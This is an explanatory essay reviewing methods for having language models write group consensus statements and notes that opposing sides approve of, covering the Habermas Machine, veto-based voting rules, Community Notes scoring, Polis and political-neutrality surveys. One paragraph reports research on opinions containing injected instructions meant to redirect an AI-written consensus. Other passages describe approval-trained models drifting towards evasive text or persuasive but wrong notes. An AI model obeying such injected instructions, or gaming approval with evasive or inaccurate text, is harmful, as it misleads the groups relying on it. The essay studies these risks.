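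Nearly all of that gain came from selection, because the fine-tuned model did no better than the prompted ones when it wrote a single draft. Fine-tuning had the larger effect on agreement ratings in general. In the researchers' regression, it raised the odds of a higher rating by about 49% over the model prompted with examples, and selection raised them by another 13%. On topics absent from the training data, the figures were 42% and 30%. It seems that fine-tuning produced better statements and selection found the ones that nobody in the group rejected.

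Neither measure distinguishes a statement that presents both sides from one that avoids the question, so it also matters what the statements say. One group discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three members opposed a ban, mostly because the home is private, and the fourth wanted one because smoking burdens the health service. The selected statement supported a ban in public places but opposed one in the home, on the grounds that people should make their own decisions in a private space. Two members strongly agreed, one somewhat agreed, and the member who wanted a ban somewhat disagreed.

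That statement plainly takes the majority's position and gives the majority's reason. It offers the dissenter a concession but omits the point about the health service. In another group, four members favoured government subsidies for house prices, some with conditions, and one thought that interference would discourage people from saving. The selected statement supported subsidies for people in work, largely in one member's own words, and left out the objection. Two published examples can't establish how common such statements were, but a drafting model trained to justify a position would probably write them.

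### Were the statements generic?

Bakker and colleagues tested whether the model could be winning high ratings with generic text that would please almost anyone. They used the statements that had left out some members' opinions, because the excluded members should have liked generic text as much as the included ones did. The excluded members agreed with the statements less, by 0.47 points on the 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups' quality ratings differed by only 0.10, which could have been due to chance. The excluded members apparently thought the statements equally well written but disagreed more with their content.

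This is good evidence that the statements were not purely generic. A stock sentence saying that the issue is difficult and that people feel strongly about it would have scored the same with both sets of members.

But one-sided statements would pass the test easily. Suppose a group of five splits three to two, and the model receives three of the opinions at random and adopts the majority view among them. On average, the statement would take the side of 70% of the included members and 30% of the excluded ones. A model could also pass by evasion, leaving out exactly the claims that the included members dispute while keeping others that the excluded members dispute. The test therefore shows that the statements depended on the opinions supplied, but not that they gave each side's reasons. A direct test would have been to ask the dissenters whether the statement represented their view.

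### Why three welfare functions gave the same result

Bakker and colleagues also compared selecting statements by the average, the product or the minimum of the predicted scores. None of the rules had the expected advantage when the actual ratings were combined in the same way. The only difference too large to attribute to chance was that statements chosen by the average had a higher minimum rating than those chosen by the minimum.

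The rules can in principle lead to different choices. The group rated the smoking statement 5, 7, 3 and 7, which gives an average of 5.5 and a minimum of 3. Suppose another draft had only asked smokers to be considerate of the people they live with, and everyone had rated it 5. The original statement would still have the higher average and product, but the vaguer one would have the higher minimum.

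That can happen only if the batch contains such a draft. The researchers tried to vary the drafts by shuffling the order of the opinions each time. But all 16 came from one model, trained on one kind of statement, with a sampling setting that excluded its less likely words. If every draft took the majority's position with slightly different concessions, the majority's favourite might often have been the draft the dissenter disliked least. The researchers give a similar explanation, that choosing by the average already raised the agreement of the most dissatisfied member, so the rules tended to favour the same statements. They don't report how often the three rules picked the same draft, which would have shown how similar the drafts were.

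Errors in the reward model could also have hidden a difference. If the errors in the five predictions are independent and one member is clearly the least satisfied, the minimum has about 2.2 times the error of the average, because it depends on that member's prediction alone. This could explain why the average did better even for the least satisfied member. Srewa and colleagues found a similar result when they trained on surveys from different countries.

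Because the reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, ranking drafts by their minimum score could also have protected the wrong person. The choice of zero point does not affect the ranking by average score.

The null result therefore shows only that the choice of welfare function made little difference for small groups with moderate disagreements, given 16 drafts from one model and imperfect predictions of agreement. A policy trained on the combined score could move much further from its starting point than selecting among 16 drafts allows, and different welfare functions might then produce clearly different text.

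### The Habermas Machine

The same team's next system, the Habermas Machine, replaced scores with rankings. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The team tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 and whether to privatise the National Health Service.

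Participants wrote their opinions in private, as before. A fine-tuned Chinchilla model drafted statements, and a reward model predicted how each person would rank them. The system then ran a simulated election, using the predicted rankings as votes. The group ranked the winners of several such elections, and each member privately critiqued the top-ranked statement. The system used the critiques to write revised statements, the group ranked those, and everyone then chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one. Each question took about 15 minutes.

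Rankings avoid the comparability problem because the election uses only the order in which each person ranks the statements. They also limit the benefit of exaggeration, since someone who claims to detest a statement can only rank it last.

The election used the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by majority vote. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, and each chain is only as strong as its narrowest victory. Tessler and colleagues chose this type of method because near-identical statements don't split the vote, which matters when one model writes all the statements.

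After the critique round, participants in three sets of groups chose the revised statement over the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it because they had put effort into the revision, so the researchers had new groups write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked the statements from the version with the critiques higher.

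To compare the machine with people, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator and offered them a bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were about a fifth longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals, and neither they nor the machine had a critique round.

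Another 155 people who had taken no part in the discussions judged the statements. They rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective than the human mediators' statements. Their ratings didn't differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly. This is the study's most direct evidence on coverage, and it suggests that the machine's advantage in approval didn't come from representing the minority better.

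### How much weight minorities received

The researchers also measured the minority's influence directly. They converted the opinions and the winning statements into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and estimated how much each opinion contributed to the statement. A later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2025), reports that the initial statements reflected majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. Critiques seem to have given dissenters an effective way to get their points into the text.

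According to the essay, the measure is imperfect because a good compromise may resemble none of the original opinions. Embeddings capture a text's subject as well as its position, so a statement that mentions a minority's concern in order to dismiss it could still be close to the minority's opinion.

The groups were less divided about the questions after deliberating, while groups that had only exchanged opinions without a mediator were not. Support for the majority's position also increased. A statement can therefore incorporate the minority's points while the minority moves towards the majority, and the measure of division alone doesn't show who moved.

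Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that minorities had this influence only on average and that the Schulze method does not guarantee it. With the earlier invented scores for the four answers about abortion, a group of three supporters of legal abortion and two opponents would choose the answer arguing for legal abortion. That answer beats each of the others by three votes to two, even though both opponents rank it last. Averaging the scores would also select it, but multiplying them would still select the two-sided answer.

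Chooi and colleagues propose a rule that gives every minority a veto in proportion to its size. A coalition can block a statement if its members all prefer enough other statements to it. Larger coalitions need fewer such statements. A coalition of 40% of the voters needs more than 60% of the statements, while one of 60% needs more than 40%. The statements that no coalition can block form the *proportional veto core*.

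In the abortion example, the two opponents can block the answer arguing for legal abortion because they prefer the other three answers, or 75% of the four, to it. The three supporters can block the answer against legal abortion for the same reason. They can also block the evasive answer, because they prefer two of the four answers to it. Nobody can block the two-sided answer.

But the percentages depend on how often the model writes each type of answer. If 70% of its drafts were evasive and each other type made up 10%, the opponents would prefer 80% of the drafts to a two-sided one and could block it, leaving only the evasive answer unblocked. The Schulze method avoids this problem because extra copies of a draft don't change its result.

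Chooi and colleagues see the veto's dependence on the model's drafts as an advantage. In their example, a model writes 99 neutral summaries and one insult to a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method picks the insult, but the veto lets even a small minority block it because it is so unusual among the drafts. The veto therefore shifts power from the majority to whoever decides what counts as a normal draft. If the model habitually hedged, hedged drafts would count as normal.

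### Searching more statements

Sixteen drafts may also be too few to include a good compromise. Chooi and colleagues prove how many drafts are enough to find one that is almost in the veto core of everything the model could write. They measure closeness to the core by the *critical ε*, which is zero for a statement in the core. For any other statement, it is roughly the share of all voters that a blocking coalition would have to lose before it could no longer block the statement. In the worst case, halving the permitted ε requires about four times as many drafts.

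The tests needed far fewer voters and statements. The researchers had a language model play 100 voters with varied backgrounds, write a statement for each, and rank all 100 statements from each voter's perspective. Voting rules then chose a statement using only 20 voters and 20 statements. On abortion, a veto-based rule had an average critical ε of 0.0008, compared with 0.0108 for the Schulze method and 0.0609 for a statement chosen at random.

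They also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement itself. It did well with the mixed population but badly when all the voters were conservative:

| How the statement on abortion was chosen | Critical ε, all voters | Critical ε, conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto-based rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Written by a model given only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Written by a model given 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
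| Written by a model given descriptions of 20 voters | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Chosen at random | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

With conservative voters, a model that had 20 of their statements to work from did worse than random choice. The voters were simulated by a model that may have caricatured conservatives. Still, the result suggests a risk for any method that selects among a model's drafts. If the model misjudges the group's middle ground, all of its drafts may be far from it, and even a fair vote among them would not correct that.

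Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, apply fairness while writing the text instead of choosing between finished drafts. They represent each person by a language model prompted with that person's opinion. At every step, a search procedure considers several possible next tokens (words or parts of words) and looks for a continuation that does well for the person it suits least. A person's score for a statement is the logarithm of the probability that their model would write it. No people rated the statements, but by this type of measure the search served the worst-off person better than the Habermas Machine did.

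Searching for the statement that is most probable under every participant's model could also produce short platitudes, unless something else in the system prevents it. Each extra token multiplies the statement's probability by a number below one, so lengthening a statement can only lower its score. If each token has a probability of one half, ten more tokens make the statement about a thousand times less probable. Predictable phrases also score higher than unusual ones, and the reasons that distinguish one side's position are often unusual.

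### Support without substance

Tessler and colleagues raise this danger themselves in the 2025 essay. They found the Habermas Machine's statements informative in small groups, but warn that maximising endorsement in much larger ones might lead to short, bland statements. They suggest working in stages as one remedy. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find a statement for each table. It would then look for agreement among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the text at every stage, although a minority's argument might drop out at the first stage if its members were scattered across the tables.

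An experiment with human writers shows that a policy with more support does not always have more substance. In *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a teaching tool in which students write a policy and see how much support it would have. A language model predicts the support of 90 people from interviews with them about the minimum wage and about hiring domestic or foreign workers. Its predictions matched the positions that the interviewees had stated beforehand 82% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned 44 students to two versions of the tool. One group could listen to the interviewees explaining their views, and the other saw only the distribution of support.

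The researchers scored the policies separately for quality:

Q = V · (S/3 + J/2 + P) / 3

V is 1 for a valid attempt and 0 otherwise. S, from 0 to 3, measures how specific the policy is. J, from 0 to 2, measures how well it is justified. P is 1 if it acknowledges other perspectives and 0 otherwise. A language model did the scoring, after the researchers checked it against two human coders on 12 statements.

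Both groups of students started with predicted support near 50% and raised it to between 70% and 75%. But those who had heard the interviewees scored 0.59 on average for acknowledging other perspectives, compared with 0.31 for the others. They also scored higher on overall quality, at 0.46 against 0.35, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The groups did not differ clearly in specificity or justification.

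Some students described raising predicted support without engaging with anyone's reasons. One, who saw only the numbers, tried to sound neutral by adding "more and more words that kind of mask the meaning". Another, who had heard the interviewees, concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". The same habits would make a language model evasive if training rewarded only predicted approval. However, the students were maximising a model's predictions, and the 90 interviewees might have supported the statements less than the model predicted.

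A system could use a score like Q alongside predicted agreement to select drafts, but the parts of Q need separate attention because different answers can get the same total. On abortion, an evasive answer would score zero. A two-sided answer that proposed no policy could score 0.67, with full marks for justification and perspectives. A detailed bill with thorough arguments that ignored the other side would also score 0.67. The perspectives part, P, distinguishes these two answers, but a single sentence about opponents might be enough to earn it.

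### Should there be a consensus statement at all?

Other critics question the aim of maximising agreement. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, the philosopher of technology Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that people who submit opinions to a machine in isolation aren't deliberating. Sætra also argues that people learn to respect each other's values through friction with one another, and that a system that maximises agreement may find a compromise in wording while leaving the conflict unresolved. He points out that the Habermas Machine study didn't measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another, and warns that people may not examine a statement closely if they believe a machine is neutral.

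Tessler and colleagues report in their essay that, in surveys after the experiments, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt one. They concede that private, mediated exchanges lack the trust and empathy of conversation, and leave open whether an agreement needs trust and empathy to last.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts two more objections. Volpe argues that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should be organised to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández argues that every choice of optimisation target, training data and aggregation rule reflects a view of what deliberation is for. The second objection applies to all the methods for combining group rewards. For example, a developer who maximises approval has already decided that a text the minority can tolerate is better than one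 that states the minority's objection plainly.

A system can produce the second type of text if its designers ask for it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* notes that common ground can be a description of the dispute, such as "we agree on X but disagree on Y", as well as a statement of the form "We believe ABC", which the experiments used. People on both sides could endorse such a description as accurate without giving up their positions. To be a two-sided answer rather than an evasive one, it would have to include the reasons for each position on Y as well as name the disagreement.

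### Several statements instead of one

Designers can also produce several statements instead of seeking a single text that everyone endorses. In *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) produce a slate of statements that may contradict one another, with a limit on the total number of words. Each part of the population controls a share of the words proportional to its size. If 90% of people hold one opinion and 10% hold the opposite, their statements get 90% and 10% of the words.

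The PROSE system starts by looking for statements that people would rate very highly. It asks GPT-4o to write one that appeals to as many people as possible, and then predicts who would approve of it. If those people's combined shares of the slate's words cover the statement's length, the statement joins the slate and the system removes them from the search. If not, the system tries other lengths and then lowers the standard of approval. People who dislike a statement can use their words on another, so the statement doesn't have to be weakened to win their approval.

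The researchers tested PROSE on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on suggestions by 41 residents for improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. In the Bowling Green test, the slate had 164 words, four for each resident. Residents' estimated average satisfaction with the statement representing them was 3.54 on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 3.06 when GPT-4o wrote the slate from a single prompt. PROSE also had the highest estimated average on all three sets of reviews. A separate GPT-4o procedure produced these estimates, so they don't show what the residents would have thought.

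On abortion, a slate for an evenly divided population would resemble a two-sided answer, with half the words for each position. It would include both sides whether or not either approved of seeing the other's case. If the population were divided 90 to 10, a slate would give the minority 10 words in every 100, which may be too few to explain a reason. Proportional space is fair to the number of people who hold each view, but equal space might better serve a reader who wants to understand the dispute.

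All these systems give participants' text to a language model, and some participants may try to exploit this. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studied opinions containing instructions meant to redirect an AI-written consensus, and found that their effect depended on the balance of opinions in the group and on the rhetorical strategy. A fair aggregation rule offers limited protection, because an instruction that influences the drafting model can affect every draft before anyone votes.

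## Rewarding approval from people who usually disagree

The social network X, formerly Twitter, selects texts that opposing groups approve of, on a much larger scale than any consensus-statement experiment. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write short corrections to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the corrections. X displays a correction under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Researchers call this way of scoring texts *bridging*.

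### How Community Notes scores a note

The programme began in 2021 as Birdwatch, which at first recommended a note if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". A large enough faction could reach that threshold alone. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, replaced the rule with a model that predicts every rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Ratings of "helpful", "somewhat helpful" and "not helpful" count as 1, 0.5 and 0. μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how lenient rater u is, and f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of viewpoints. The product of f_u and f_n raises the predicted rating if both are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The note term, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints explain. X shows a note if this term is at least 0.40, labels it unhelpful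 at −0.08 or below, and otherwise waits for more ratings.

The model is not given the positions of raters and notes. It estimates them together with the other terms by minimising the squared errors of its predictions plus a penalty on the size of each number. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of each rater or note term but only 0.03 times the square of each position, so the fit attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible.

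Suppose that an average note would get 0.5 from every rater, and that every rater's position is either +1 or −1. Only raters at +1 have judged a new note, and all of them found it helpful. The explanation with the smallest penalty attributes five sixths of the extra 0.5 of approval to viewpoint and one sixth to the note, so the note term is about 0.08 and X doesn't show the note. If as many raters at −1 also find it helpful, viewpoint no longer explains the approval, and the note term rises to nearly 0.5. More approval from one side can't substitute for approval from the other. If 90 raters at +1 approve of a note and 10 at −1 reject it, the note passes the old 84% test, but its note term is about zero.

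Wojcik and colleagues ran the model twice. Between runs, they removed raters who had matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with authors whose notes had scored poorly. These filters removed about half of the raters. They keep out careless or malicious people, but can also exclude persistent dissenters.

In a survey of Twitter users in December 2021, Democrats found the notes chosen by this type of model about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes from simpler rules, and Republicans found them about 10 points more helpful. But in April 2022, nearly 80% of Democrats and only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful, so bridging doesn't ensure that both sides approve equally.

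The core model still has the same penalties and thresholds, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). X has added more models around it, including some for particular topics and groups.

### An average that depends on who rates

Community Notes needs only the ratings, whereas a developer who takes the minimum over named groups has to choose the groups and find out who belongs to each. The Community Notes formula also differs from a minimum. The note term is the extra approval the model predicts from a rater at zero on the axis. With raters at +1 and −1, and ignoring the small effect of the penalties, this term lies halfway between the two sides' average ratings, so both sides get equal weight however many people rated on each.

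The threshold makes this average act more like a minimum. If an average note gets 0.5, a note needs an average of 0.9 across the two sides to reach the 0.40 threshold. Since no rating can exceed 1, neither side's average can then be below 0.8. But training a policy to maximise the note term would not impose this lower limit. With the invented scores for the four answers about abortion, the note term, like any equally weighted average, would be highest for the two-sided answer, while the minimum is highest for the evasive one.

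The weights are equal only if the two sides are equally far from zero. Suppose supporters of legal abortion are at +0.5 and opponents at −1. The prediction for a rater at zero then gives supporters twice the weight of opponents, which is enough for the answer arguing for legal abortion to win. The raters influence where zero falls, because the penalty on their positions is smallest when zero is close to most of them. If one side has more raters, the score can therefore tilt towards that side, even if neither side changes its opinion of the answers.

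The rater term also assumes that people who rate everything low are strict. If every available note ignored one side's concerns, that side's members would also rate everything low, and the model would partly correct for their dissatisfaction as if it were strictness. Equalising the groups' average scores has the same flaw.

In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million people. They interpret the main axis as left versus right, but warn that the small minority of raters who cast most of the ratings may determine its shape.

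They also found that one axis is too few. On a slightly later set of ratings, a model with no axis had a typical error of 0.377 when predicting ratings it had not seen. One axis reduced the error to 0.309 and a second to 0.290, while a third barely helped. The second axis seems to reflect trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Two Republican voters may disagree about a vaccine note because only one trusts its source, and a single left–right axis can't represent that disagreement.

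X published 71.5% of the notes nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest from it, counting only notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right. Adding the axis to the formula would not by itself get the notes furthest from the middle published, because their note terms are low in both versions of the model. Designers would have to decide whether a note must win approval across both divides or only one. Anyone who wants an answer about abortion to satisfy both parties faces the same decision, since religious and secular members of one party may also disagree.

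### Polis multiplies the groups' agreement

Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, keeps distinct groups but finds them in the votes. Participants submit short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. As Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain, the software places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and divides them into two to five clusters. Each statement then gets a score for group-aware consensus:

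C(c) = P(g₁, c) × P(g₂, c) × …

P(g, c) = (1 + agreements in group g) / (2 + votes in group g)

P(g, c) estimates the probability that a member of group g agrees with statement c. The added 1 and 2 keep small samples from producing extreme estimates and give a group that hasn't voted an estimate of 0.5. Suppose two groups each have eight voters. If all eight agree in one group and four agree in the other, the estimates are 0.9 and 0.5 and their product is 0.45. If six agree in each, both estimates are 0.7 and the product is 0.49, so the statement with more even support scores higher.

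Each cluster counts equally regardless of size, so a small cluster can give a low score to a statement that a large one strongly supports. A pass counts as a vote but not as agreement, so a statement too vague for people to agree or disagree with should score poorly, though a platitude that everyone endorses would still score well. As with Community Notes, the result depends on who takes part, because different participants can produce different clusters, and so can different statements.

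### Training a writer on predicted ratings

Both systems choose among texts that people have written. In June 2025, researchers from several universities and X proposed using the Community Notes score to train a language model. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, call the method Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback. It would work as follows:

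1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how various types of rater would judge a new note.
2. Combine the predicted ratings to estimate the note term that the new note would get.
3. Use this estimate as the reward for training the model that writes notes.

This is a form of training against several group reward models. The groups are types of rater instead of demographic groups, and the note term is the aggregation rule. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which ones appear.

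Li and colleagues expect a note-writing model trained only on this reward to settle quickly on a safe, bland style, which they call "optimally inoffensive". They also warn that it might learn to write persuasive but wrong notes, because raters can mistake polish for accuracy. Both are predictions, not experimental results. Because the note term is an average rather than a minimum, any blandness would come mainly from the raters' tastes, as with a single pooled reward.

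Their proposed remedy is to reward novelty as well as predicted approval. A writer could earn credit for an unusual style, or for a framing or line of research that other notes had not tried. They give no formula, and the results would depend heavily on how novelty is defined. An evasive answer about abortion would be stylistically novel if it were written as a sonnet, and a plain two-sided answer would stop being novel once the policy wrote it regularly. Rewarding new content would improve coverage more, because writers would earn credit for arguments that existing texts omit, but they could also earn it with fringe claims.

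As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from a note writer trained this way. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same name for a different method in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained one model to predict which of two scientific papers had more citations, then used its judgements to train another model to propose research ideas. Citation counts measure popularity regardless of whether the researchers citing a paper usually disagree, so the method involves no bridging.

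X has moved closer to the original proposal. In February 2026 it began testing notes that an AI drafts and contributors help improve. Keith Coleman of X described the feature as a route to "continuous learning from community feedback", according to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), but X has not published a training result. Other AI note writers with public designs rely on prompting. For example, the bot that Nathan Young describes in *World's First AI Community Note* (2025) sends a post to an AI search service and drafts a note from what it finds.

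### How model-written notes fared with real raters

X has allowed AI accounts to submit notes since September 2025, so researchers can see how people who disagree with each other respond to a model's writing. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI note writer for three months. One model searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources across the ideological spectrum. Another decided whether the post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. Neither model received existing notes or ratings.

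The writer produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on posts in the same sample. About half of the posts received notes from both. The researchers analysed 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people, grouped as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning by their position on the Community Notes axis. The table gives average ratings from a regression that accounts for differences between individual notes and raters.

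| Raters | Human-written notes | Model-written notes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.754 | 0.849 | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 0.785 | 0.883 | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 0.726 | 0.738 | 0.012 |

All three groups rated the model's notes higher than the human-written ones, but the advantage on the right is small enough that it could be due to chance. The gap between left and right also grew, from about 0.03 for the human-written notes to 0.11 for the model's. When the regression treats viewpoint as continuous, the advantage disappears at about +0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left, and raters further right than +0.55 would prefer the human-written notes.

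X nevertheless displayed a smaller share of the model's notes than of human notes, 13.07% compared with 18.02%. Timing explains at least part of this. AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. The penalty on the note term pulls it towards zero more strongly when there are few ratings. Li and Bakker therefore recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The model's notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The advantage was modest when the same person rated a note of each kind on the same post. The two notes tied in 71.0% of these comparisons, the model's note was rated higher in 15.8%, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2%.

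There is little sign that the model won approval by leaving things out. Its notes averaged 36 words, nine more than the human ones, and cited more sources. When raters who found fault with a note chose their reasons from a list, they selected missing key points almost equally often for both kinds of note. They called the model's notes argumentative or biased less often (15.4% against 22.3%) but unnecessary more often (36.6% against 25.7%), frequently because the model had corrected a joke or an opinion as if it were a factual claim. The model had never been trained to maximise approval, so we can't tell from its notes whether such training would make a model's notes bland.

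*AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a larger study from the R Street Institute, a think tank, reports even better results for AI writers. It covers seven months of public data and 31,464 notes from 24 AI accounts. X displayed 18.0% of these notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. On political topics, the figures were 15.8% and 5.7%. Among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones were judged helpful.

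The comparison doesn't hold the posts constant, which probably explains much of the difference. In Li and Bakker's sample, X displayed 18.02% of human-written notes, about twice the rate Purnell found for human notes in general. People seem to do much better on the flagged posts that AI accounts can respond to. The share of favourable verdicts is also a poor measure of bridging, because it excludes notes that X's filter blocked for having support from only one side. A writer whose notes often divided raters could still have a high success rate on the rest.

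Approval also doesn't guarantee accuracy. The Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that an AI account proposed a note that wrongly dated a genuine video of the October 2025 "No Kings" protest in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post he later deleted. Another bot wrote that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021, apparently without information about his second term, and raters rejected that note too. Human raters were a safeguard in these cases, but a policy trained on predicted ratings would learn from a model of those raters, which might miss errors that a person would find by checking.

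### From factual corrections to disputes about values

Community Notes discourages evasion partly by requiring each note to address a particular claim and letting raters fault it for weak sources or missing points. A note that only called the issue complicated would probably fail, even if it offended nobody. A developer could do the same for political answers by asking raters whether an answer gives specific reasons and supports its factual claims, as well as whether they approve of it.

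Agreement on notes may not carry over to a chatbot's answers. If a note corrected a false figure for how many abortions take place late in pregnancy, supporters and opponents of legal abortion could both check the source, but no source can settle whether abortion should be legal. Even among notes, agreement is much rarer on divisive subjects. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X had published 27.2% of notes about scams and fraud, but only 6.7% of those about immigration and 6.3% of those about Israel and Gaza. The words most typical of published notes near the centre of the axis included "scam" and "giveaway". The researchers didn't test whether wording or tone helps a note on a contested subject win approval from both sides, which is what a developer training a chatbot would most need to know.

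X can also leave a post without a note when no text wins approval from both sides, and it publishes only about 11% of notes. But a chatbot asked about abortion has to reply. If neither side will approve of a full answer, training on the note term still rewards the least disliked reply most, and that reply may be evasive. Note writers can avoid difficult subjects by choosing which posts to correct, but a chatbot can avoid them only by discussing something easier in its answer.

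## What people on opposing sides approve of

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposed a standard for choosing between full answers to political questions based on whether people on opposing sides say they approve of them. In 2026, Stray and colleagues applied this standard in a survey of 7,434 people in the United States.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray argued that when a user asks about a controversial subject, a chatbot should by default give the answer that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their view, with the same percentage approving on every side. This idea, *maximum equal approval*, draws on Wikipedia's neutrality policy, under which editors try to describe a dispute so that all major participants agree that the article presents their views accurately.

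In this proposal, people would approve of an answer if they thought it represented their view fairly among others, even if it wasn't the answer they wanted. An evasive answer should fail that test.

As an illustration, Stray repeatedly asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer was that it was not, another was that it might be, and a third listed arguments for and against. Stray expected the third to come closest to maximum equal approval, but didn't survey anyone, and thought that even the best answer to this question might get only 20% approval from each side. Stray also suggested training a model to predict each side's verdicts and using the predictions to tune a chatbot. That amounts to training against group reward models, with the sides of a dispute as the groups.

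The 2026 paper gives a formal definition. Let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval that two sides give to answer y to prompt x. An answer is *Pareto efficient* if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The efficient answers form the Pareto frontier, P(x), and the answer with maximum equal approval is:

y* = the answer in P(x) with the smallest f(s₁, s₂)

Here f measures imbalance, for which the researchers mainly used the gap between the scores, |s₁ − s₂|. The definition includes only efficient answers because an answer that both sides detest equally also has a gap of zero.

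If an efficient answer gets the same score from both sides, it also has the highest minimum score, because any answer with a higher minimum would score better with both sides, and then the first answer wouldn't be efficient. Stray and colleagues expect most questions to have such an answer, because small changes in wording can shift approval slightly from one side to the other. When one exists, maximum equal approval picks the same answer as the per-answer minimum and has the same weakness. With the invented abortion scores used earlier, both methods choose the evasive answer.

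The two rules can pick different answers when there are only a few to choose from. If one answer scores 0.80 with the first side and 0.60 with the second, and another scores 0.58 and 0.75, the second answer has the smaller gap (0.17 against 0.20) but the first has the higher minimum. The rules can disagree like this only if the two answers favour opposite sides. When two efficient answers favour the same side, the one with the smaller gap always has the higher minimum, because the less satisfied side likes it more.

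### How the survey worked

The survey's dataset, PARETO, covers 20 issues on which Americans disagree about values, including gun control, school vouchers and universal basic income. For each issue, Stray and colleagues searched past opinion polls for a question that captured the main disagreement, and used participants' answers to assign them to a side. Someone who favoured both a $15 minimum wage and the death penalty counted as liberal on the first issue and conservative on the second, whatever their party. Each participant answered questions on four issues, and most took a mix of liberal and conservative positions. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the general left–right divide.

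The researchers took all but one of the 200 prompts from Reddit and edited them lightly. Each issue had ten prompts, two at each of five levels from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. They ranged from "Do you agree or disagree with the death penalty?" to "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" The researchers wrote the other one, a neutral question about school vouchers, because they couldn't find a suitable post.

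Each prompt got eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. For the other three, GPT-5.4 wrote two one-sided answers and condensed them into a balanced one, which is two-sided in the sense used here. Half of the two-sided answers put the case for the policy first, and half put it second.

Participants read one answer on each of four issues without knowing which model had written it. They rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", "This AI response is fair" and "This AI response includes my view". The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", and used the approval statement for their main results. A score of 0.68 is therefore an average rating slightly below "agree" (0.75), not the share of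 people who approved.

Each answer got only about 19 ratings, too few to compare single answers reliably, so the researchers compared types of answer instead, averaging over the ten prompts on each issue.

### Two-sided answers did best on most issues

The table gives average approval over all 20 issues. The last two columns give the percentage of issues on which each type was efficient and on which it had maximum equal approval among the eight types.

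| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Efficient | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
| GPT, two-sided | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
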